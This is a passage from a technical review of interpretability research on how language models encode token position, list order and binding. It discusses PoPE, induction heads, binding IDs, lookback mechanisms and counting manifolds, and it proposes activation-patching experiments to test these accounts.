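In a rotary head, the angles φ_q and φ_k come from the tokens' vectors, so a token's content can change the distance at which the attention score is highest. Suppose the key for "Mary" is 0.5 radians ahead of the key for "John" in a pair of dimensions that rotates by 0.1 radians per token. That pair's contribution to the score then peaks at a distance five tokens greater for "Mary" than for "John".

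Gopalakrishnan and colleagues remove this interaction with a scheme called polar coordinate position embedding, or PoPE. Content determines only the lengths, and position determines the angles:

score = sum over c of μ_q,c μ_k,c cos((n − m)θ_c + δ_c).

Each length μ is ln(1 + e^x), where x is an entry of the ordinary query or key, so μ can't be negative. Training sets the offset δ_c, which is the same for every token.

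They tested the scheme on a task that requires finding a repeated token and moving a given number of places from it. The model receives 20 to 40 different letters, then one of them again, then a shift between −15 and +15. In "NZTUIGWkXFrhCJDzscat, N, +4", the answer is "I", four places after the first "N". An ordinary induction head performs a shift of +1.

Tags could in principle solve the other shifts too, but the model would need a separate kind of tag for each. With a positive shift, the target letter could store, for example, which letter came four places before it. With a negative shift, the target comes before the repeated letter's first copy, so the causal mask prevents it from storing anything about that copy. The first copy would have to collect the letters before it instead.

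Gopalakrishnan and colleagues trained eight-layer models on a million examples, with three runs for each type of encoding:

| Encoding | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| PoPE | 94.8% |
| Rotary, half the channels | 28.5% |
| Distance penalty (ALiBi), half the heads | 27.4% |
| Rotary, all channels | 11.2% |
| Learned position vectors | 10.1% |
| Sinusoidal position vectors | 1.9% |

The models with learned or sinusoidal position vectors had addresses to copy but did no better than the rotary models, so the lack of an address can't be the only difficulty. The sinusoidal model did no better than guessing among the 52 possible letters. Leaving half the channels unrotated makes it easier to match content, but Gopalakrishnan and colleagues argue that content still interferes with position in the rotated half.

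The success of PoPE supports this explanation, but it doesn't show that ordinary rotary models can't do the task. A rotary query can represent a shift as an angle, just as it could represent the distance between two copies. These models may simply have failed to learn this from a million examples. Gopalakrishnan and colleagues don't analyse how the PoPE model finds its answers, so its accuracy isn't evidence that it uses a pointer.

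The advantage is much smaller for ordinary text. PoPE lowered perplexity from 21.55 to 21.33 in models with 124 million parameters, and from 15.85 to 15.45 in models with 774 million. Ordinary text may rarely require a model to move an arbitrary distance from a repeated token.

PoPE also changed which frequencies the models used. The 124-million-parameter rotary model concentrated on a few frequencies, while its PoPE counterpart used a wider range, including the fastest ones in every layer except the first. When models trained on sequences of 1,024 tokens were tested on books at lengths of up to 10,240 tokens, the rotary models became much worse at prediction, while the PoPE models still predicted well without further training.

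### Absolute and relative position in two-layer models

*Rethinking Associative Memory Mechanism in Induction Head* (Wang and Sato, 2025) compares absolute and relative encoding in two-layer models. The relative encoding adds a fixed random vector r_(−s) to the key of the token s places back, so it isn't rotary. Queries and values contain only token embeddings, so a first-layer head, like one in a rotary model, has no absolute position to copy.

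They generated random sequences in which each "trigger" token was always followed by the same output token. An induction head can predict the output when the trigger recurs if the first layer has learned a previous-token head.

The mathematical analysis simplifies training to one update for each of three weight matrices, starting with the one nearest the output. The result for absolute encoding comes from earlier work by Bietti and colleagues. The strength of the link from position t to position t − 1 falls roughly as 1/t, so if the first trigger is equally likely to appear at any position, the link at position 200 is about a tenth as strong as the one at position 20.

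Wang and Sato prove that the corresponding link in the relative model is equally strong at every position. The absolute model has to learn a separate link for each position, while the relative model can combine what it learns at all positions into links with the single vector r_(−1).

The relative model has a different weakness. Its queries contain only token embeddings, so it has to learn a link between r_(−1) and every token. Unlike the absolute model, it can't find the previous token when the current token never appeared in training. A rotary head that gives all tokens the same query, as in the construction above, would avoid this problem.

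They then trained models in full on sequences of 256 tokens. The relative model learned more than 90% of the intended links. The absolute model failed to learn most of the links beyond position 128, although its training sequences were twice that long.

A second test used models trained on 128 tokens and extended the evaluation to 256:

| Model | Accuracy, up to 128 | Accuracy, up to 256 | Attention score, up to 128 | Attention score, up to 256 |
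|---|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute | 82.8% | 79.3% | 0.546 | 0.198 |
| Relative | 87.3% | 89.7% | 0.951 | 0.934 |

The absolute model's attention score fell by almost two thirds, but its accuracy fell by only 3.5 percentage points. One likely reason is that many triggers had already appeared in the first 128 tokens, where the previous-token head still worked, so the induction head could use a tag from there. The model should be less accurate when a trigger first appears later, which Wang and Sato identify as one of the worst cases.

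These results favour relative encoding for building induction heads, but the 1/t result doesn't necessarily apply to GPT-2. GPT-2 was trained for many steps, and its most precise previous-token head combines signals from several earlier heads instead of learning a separate link for every position.

### A test for distance between repeats

None of these experiments tests whether a rotary model stores the distance between two copies of a token. Barbero and colleagues don't report which frequencies induction heads use. The theory suggests that a distance signal is possible and that induction heads should match tags in slow pairs, but both predictions need to be tested on trained models.

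An experimenter could test for a distance signal by changing the position numbers used in the rotation while leaving the text unchanged. In the example sentence, the tokens up to "store" would keep their numbers, and the numbers from the comma onward would increase by 2. The two copies of "John" would then be 8 positions apart instead of 6. The names would stay in the same order and on the same sides of "and", and the comma would still be one position before the second "John".

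The next step would be to save the outputs of the duplicate-token and induction heads at the second "John" and patch them into an ordinary run. In that run, "Mary" is eight positions before the second "John", so a distance signal should make later heads avoid "Mary" and raise the score of "John". If the changed numbers only disrupted the match between the two copies, later heads should become less likely to avoid "John" but not start avoiding "Mary".

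An experimenter can also change position numbers in GPT-2, but the new position vectors enter the residual stream at the input and can affect every layer. In a rotary model, the experimenter could change the numbers for one head at a time, which would help identify the heads that measure the distance.

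## Order labels and pointers in larger models

Given "The coffee is in Box Z, the stone is in Box M", a language model should complete "Box Z contains the" with "coffee". As in the name task, one token appears twice, here "Z", and the model has to use the first occurrence to choose between other words, here "coffee" and "stone". Most of the models tested on such lists use rotary encoding, so they have no position vector to copy. Several studies report that these models find the answer through a label such as "first pair" rather than a distance in tokens.

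### Labels that link a name to its partner

Feng and Steinhardt (2023), in *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, gave LLaMA-30b, a Meta model, short texts in which Alice lives in the capital of France and Bob in the capital of Thailand. The model then had to name the city where one of them lives. They propose that the model adds a label to each name and a matching label to that person's country:

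vector at the k-th name = f(name) + b_k

vector at the k-th country = g(country) + c_k.

They call these labels binding IDs. When the question mentions Bob, the model looks for the country whose label matches his.

To test this, they estimated the difference between the second and first labels by averaging over 500 samples, so that particular names and countries cancelled out. They then added this difference to the first country and subtracted it from the second, which swapped the labels but not the words. Accuracy fell from 0.99 to 0.00 for questions about the first person and from 1.00 to 0.03 for the second. Swapping the labels on the names had the same effect, and swapping both pairs at once brought accuracy back to at least 0.97. Using random vectors of the same length instead had almost no effect.

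Feng and Steinhardt also changed the position numbers used in the rotation, gradually moving the two names past each other. The probabilities hardly changed, although the answers should have reversed if the model relied on token position to link each person to a country. When they moved the countries instead, the later one became slightly more likely, whichever person it belonged to.

The model therefore doesn't use token distance to link a name to its country when it answers. But the test left the stored vectors unchanged, so it can't show how the model computed the labels. Even labels originally computed from token positions would have remained in those vectors.

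The labels also work across different layouts. In texts with three people, Feng and Steinhardt removed the labels and inserted ones from another task, which lists all the names before any of the countries. Accuracy was 0.87 with the inserted labels, 0.88 with the original labels and 0.30 with no labels. Names and countries are different distances apart in the two layouts, so the labels can't simply encode that distance.

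This doesn't show that the labels mean "second" and "third". In a related test on LLaMA-13b, mixtures of binding IDs also worked, as long as the two labels were far enough apart. Swapping the second and third labels on both names and countries should therefore restore accuracy just as well.

### A direction that follows list order

In *Representational Analysis of Binding in Language Models*, Dai, Heinzerling and Inui (2024) provide better evidence that the labels follow list order. They gave Llama2-7B lists of seven boxes and their contents, followed by a question about one box. They applied principal component analysis to the vectors at the box's letter in the question, the letter's second occurrence. In middle layers such as layer 8, one component increased with the box's place in the list.

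Dai and colleagues then moved the vector for the first box along this component in equal steps. In one list, the contents were coffee, stone, map, coat, string, watch and meat, so the right answer without any change was "coffee". One to six steps gave "stone", "map", "map", "string", "watch" and "meat", though three steps should have given "coat". They explain that each place in the list covers a range of values, so equal steps can land in the same range twice or skip one. Over 1,000 lists, each item's score peaked at roughly the number of steps that matched its place.

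This resembles pointer arithmetic, except that each step moves the pointer by one item instead of one token. It also shows that a change at the repeated token is enough to redirect the model, but it doesn't show whether the model normally copies the label from the first "Z".

The items in these lists are all about seven tokens long, so a shift of one item is also a shift of about seven tokens. To separate order from token position, Dai and colleagues built lists in which a repeated filler item, such as "the PC is in Box Z", changes a box's token position but leaves it second among the different boxes. They also added other filler words. They conclude that the component mainly encodes order. If the model doesn't count the repeated filler, it must detect repetition before it assigns the labels.

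### A lookback, step by step

*Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (Prakash, Shapira et al., 2025) describes how a model could copy such a label from one token to another. In a lookback, the model copies a source label to two places. One copy, the address, is stored beside information that may be used later. The other, the pointer, is stored at the token where that information is used. An attention head matches the pointer with the address and retrieves the information stored beside the address, called the payload.

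Their stories have two characters, two objects and two contents. A shortened version reads: "Bob fills a bottle with beer. Carla fills a cup with coffee. What does Bob believe the bottle contains? Answer:". In Llama-3-70B-Instruct, the steps are as follows:

1. The model labels Bob as the first character, the bottle as the first object and beer as the first drink.
2. It copies the labels of Bob and the bottle to the vector at "beer". Together they form the address. The payload beside them is the label "first drink".
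3. In the question, the second "Bob" and the second "bottle" receive the same labels as their first copies. The model passes these labels to the final colon, where they form the pointer.
4. Attention from the colon matches the pointer with the address at "beer" and fetches "first drink". The model has not yet retrieved the word itself.
5. "First drink" becomes a new pointer. It matches the same label at "beer", and this time attention fetches the word "beer".

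Prakash and colleagues located the stages by patching one layer at a time, with 80 pairs of stories per experiment:

| Information | Token | Layers |
|---|---|---|
| Labels of the character and object | "Bob" and "bottle" in the story | 20–34 |
| Address, with "first drink" beside it | "beer" | 33–38 |
| "First drink" as a pointer | final colon | 34–52 |
| The word "beer" | final colon | after 56 |

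In one experiment, the correct answer to a question about the original story was "coffee", the story's second drink. The answer for another story, with different drinks, was "tea", its first drink. Patching the vector at the colon from the other story into the original at layers 34 to 52 made the model answer "beer", the original story's first drink. The vector had carried "first drink", which the model then applied to the original story. After layer 56, the same patch produced "tea", because by then the vector contained the word.

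A second experiment tested whether the address and the pointer come from the same source. Prakash and colleagues swapped the labels on the characters and objects. If the address and the pointer change together, they still match, and the answer stays the same. When the researchers froze the vectors at the drinks, only the pointer could change, and the model gave the other drink.

These experiments give stronger evidence for the route than for what the labels contain. All the stories follow the same template, so the first drink is always at about the same token position and about the same distance from the colon. The "first drink" label could therefore encode a rough location rather than order.

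Another test used BigToM, an existing collection of more varied stories. Patching between two unrelated stories at layers 33 to 51 changed the answer from "almond milk" to "oat milk", the other possibility in the original story. Unrelated stories would rarely have their first possibility at the same token position, so an order label explains this result more easily than an exact position does. But with only two possibilities, an approximate position might be enough to choose between them. Prakash and colleagues call the BigToM results preliminary.

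They distinguish lookbacks, which need the same label in two places, from induction heads, which need a tag in only one. Step 3 is more like what a duplicate-token head does, since the second "Bob" has to get a label from the first. They analyze individual heads only for the final retrieval of the answer, so they don't identify the heads that copy this label.

### Order becomes unreliable in long lists

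Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025), in *Mixing Mechanisms*, tested lists of up to 20 groups. They studied nine models from the Gemma, Qwen and Llama families, with 2 to 72 billion parameters, and ten kinds of list. Their main experiment patches the last token's vector, just before the model retrieves the answer, from one list into another. A short version has four people and what they love:

| Place in list | Original list | Source of the patch |
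|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ann, ale | Joe, ale |
| 2 | Joe, jam | Ann, pie |
| 3 | Pete, pie | Pete, jam |
| 4 | Tim, tea | Tim, tea |
| Question about | Tim | Ann |

Without the patch, the answer is "tea". With it, the answer depends on what the vector contains:

- An order label means "second group", so the model should answer "jam".
- The name "Ann" leads to Ann's group in the original list, so the model should answer "ale". Gur-Arieh and colleagues call this the lexical mechanism.
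- A direct pointer to the word "pie" should make the model answer "pie". They call this the reflexive mechanism.

A model might need the reflexive mechanism because of the causal mask. When the question is "Who loves pie?", the answer comes before "pie" in the list, so the vector at "Ann" or "Pete" can't contain the food that follows. The food's vector has to hold a pointer back to the name instead.

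To distinguish a direct pointer from the answer itself, Gur-Arieh and colleagues changed the second list so that its answer was "cod", which appears nowhere in the original. Patching just before retrieval didn't make the model answer "cod", but patching one layer later did. The earlier vector therefore held a pointer to a word that the model couldn't retrieve from the original.

In lists of 20 groups, the order label controlled the answer when it pointed to the first or last group. In the middle, it accounted for only about 20% of answers in gemma-2-2b-it, although many other answers came from nearby groups. The lexical and reflexive mechanisms pointed much more precisely to a single group. A formula for the score of group i captures this mixture:

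score_i = w_pos N(i; i_P, σ²) + w_lex [i = i_L] + w_ref [i = i_R].

N is a bell curve centred on i_P, the group that the order label points to. Its width σ also depends on i_P. The terms in square brackets equal 1 for the group that the lexical or reflexive mechanism points to, and 0 for all others.

Gur-Arieh and colleagues compared the formula's predictions with the model's own probabilities, using a measure on which 1 means identical. The full formula scored 0.95. An exact order label alone scored 0.44, below the 0.50 from giving every group the same probability. Removing the order term lowered the full formula's score to about 0.67. Order therefore matters a great deal, but only as an approximate guide.

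Lists with more groups also have more tokens, but padding shorter lists with filler sentences to the length of the 20-group list changed the results little. The weakness in the middle therefore comes mainly from the number of groups. Length does matter at larger scales, since with 10,000 tokens of filler, information about order nearly disappeared from the first half of the list, except for the first group.

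They also varied the wording of each group at random, which changed token positions slightly but left the findings the same. The models therefore probably don't rely on exact token positions. Approximate positions are harder to rule out, because in the middle of a list they would produce the same spread of answers as approximate order labels.

Patching between lists with different amounts of filler would show whether the label encodes order, absolute position, or distance from the end of the list. Suppose the first list has 20 groups of six tokens each, and the label points to group 10, around token 57. The patch then goes into a list with 20 filler tokens after each group. If the label encodes order, the answers should still cluster around group 10. If it encodes absolute position, they should move to group 3, which now contains token 57. If it encodes distance from the end, they should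 move to about group 18.

### An index for copying

Tang, Lake and Jazayeri (2026), in *Circuit explained*, traced a position index head by head in a much smaller transformer. It has two layers that read the prompt and two that write the answer, with eight heads in each. The prompt gives each symbol a colour and defines functions by example. For instance, A is red, B is blue, D is pink, and "B S D" gives pink, blue, pink. The model must then work out "A S B":

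1. In the example, pink belongs to the third token and blue to the first, so the model represents the output as 3, 1, 3.
2. In the question, A is first and B is third, so red gets the index 1 and blue gets 3.
3. Reading off 3, 1, 3 gives blue, red, blue.

The model uses the index to find where to copy from, then copies the colour. The function therefore works for any pair of symbols, including pairs that didn't occur in training.

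One head acts much like a duplicate-token head. It attends from each symbol in the definitions to the copy of that symbol in the question and retrieves the copy's index. A second head moves the index from "B" to "blue". The output head then matches the index 3 in its query with the same index in a key, and copies "blue" through its values.

Tang and colleagues projected the first head's output onto two dimensions and found separate clusters for different indices. In an earlier version of the work, *An explainable transformer circuit for compositional generalization*, Tang, Lake and Jazayeri (2025) report that removing this output together with that of a similar head destroyed the clusters in the next head's output. The models solved 98% of new problems in the earlier version and 94% in the later one.

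This is direct evidence that a head can copy a repeated token's position separately from its identity. However, the index in the question may be easy to copy because the question comes first in the sample prompts, so its third token is also the third token in the prompt. The function's example comes later, so its indices must be relative to the start of that example. The small model was also trained only on this artificial task, which requires such an index. A language model trained on ordinary text may not develop one.

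### Subtracting one count from another

In all of these circuits, a head only has to check whether two labels match. To use a distance, a model has to compare two positions to find how far apart they are. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) studies a comparison of this kind in Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. The task, predicting line breaks in text with a fixed line width, concerns the number of characters in a line, not repeated tokens.

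The model adds up the lengths of the tokens to count the characters so far. Gurnee and colleagues found that the vectors for different counts lie on a low-dimensional curved surface. Features each cover a part of this surface, much as some neurons in animals respond to particular places. Attention heads then "twist" the surface to estimate how much room is left on the line. T-Tech's *chasing the counting manifold in open llms*, a partial replication, found features in open models whose activity similarly peaks near a particular position.

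The rotation used earlier for GPT-2's position vectors shows how a head could make this comparison. Put the current count n at the angle wn on a circle, and the line width m at the angle wm. If a head rotates the count by a fixed angle wd before comparing the two, the score is

cos(w(m − n − d)).

A head's score is highest when exactly d characters remain in the line. A head with d = 6 scores highest at a count of 74 in an 80-character line and at a count of 54 in a 60-character line, because it responds to the difference between the line length and the count, whatever their values.

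Because the head's own rotation is fixed, this comparison avoids the difficulty of adding two variable distances. But each head responds most to one difference, so measuring many distances would take several heads with different rotations. The result makes it more plausible that attention heads could compute the distance between two copies of "John", but it doesn't show that any model does so.

### Comparison with the name task

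GPT-2 small's name circuit works much like a lookback, with the S-inhibition heads carrying the pointer to the last token. It has a similar weakness. Merullo and colleagues found it harder to steer a name mover to the middle of a list than to either end.

The labels may still differ between models. The signal in GPT-2 depends at least partly on the word "and", but the box lists that Dai and colleagues used have no "and" between their items, so the labels in Llama2-7B can't depend on it there. Model size may also matter, because Feng and Steinhardt found binding IDs in every sufficiently large model they tested from the Pythia and LLaMA families, and exchanging the labels worked more reliably in larger models. GPT-2 small may use "and" because it never learned a more general label for order.

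An experimenter could test whether the two tasks share a code for order by using a single model that can do both, such as Llama2-7B. The experimenter would take the average difference between the labels for the first and second boxes, then use it to change the label at the second "John" in a name sentence. If the tasks do share a code, the model should now give "John" a higher probability than "Mary". A random vector of the same length should not have this effect.

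An experimenter could test GPT-2 itself with a three-name sentence such as "When Mary, Tom and John went to the store, Mary gave a drink to". They would replace the S-inhibition heads' output with their output from the same sentence about Anna, Luke and Paul, in which Anna is the repeated name. This removes any useful information about the repeated name except its position. If the signal means "first name", the name movers should avoid attending only to "Mary". If it means "before 'and'", they should avoid attending to "Mary" and "Tom" about equally. If it depends on "and" coming immediately after the repeated name, it should no longer single out "Mary", because a comma follows her name.
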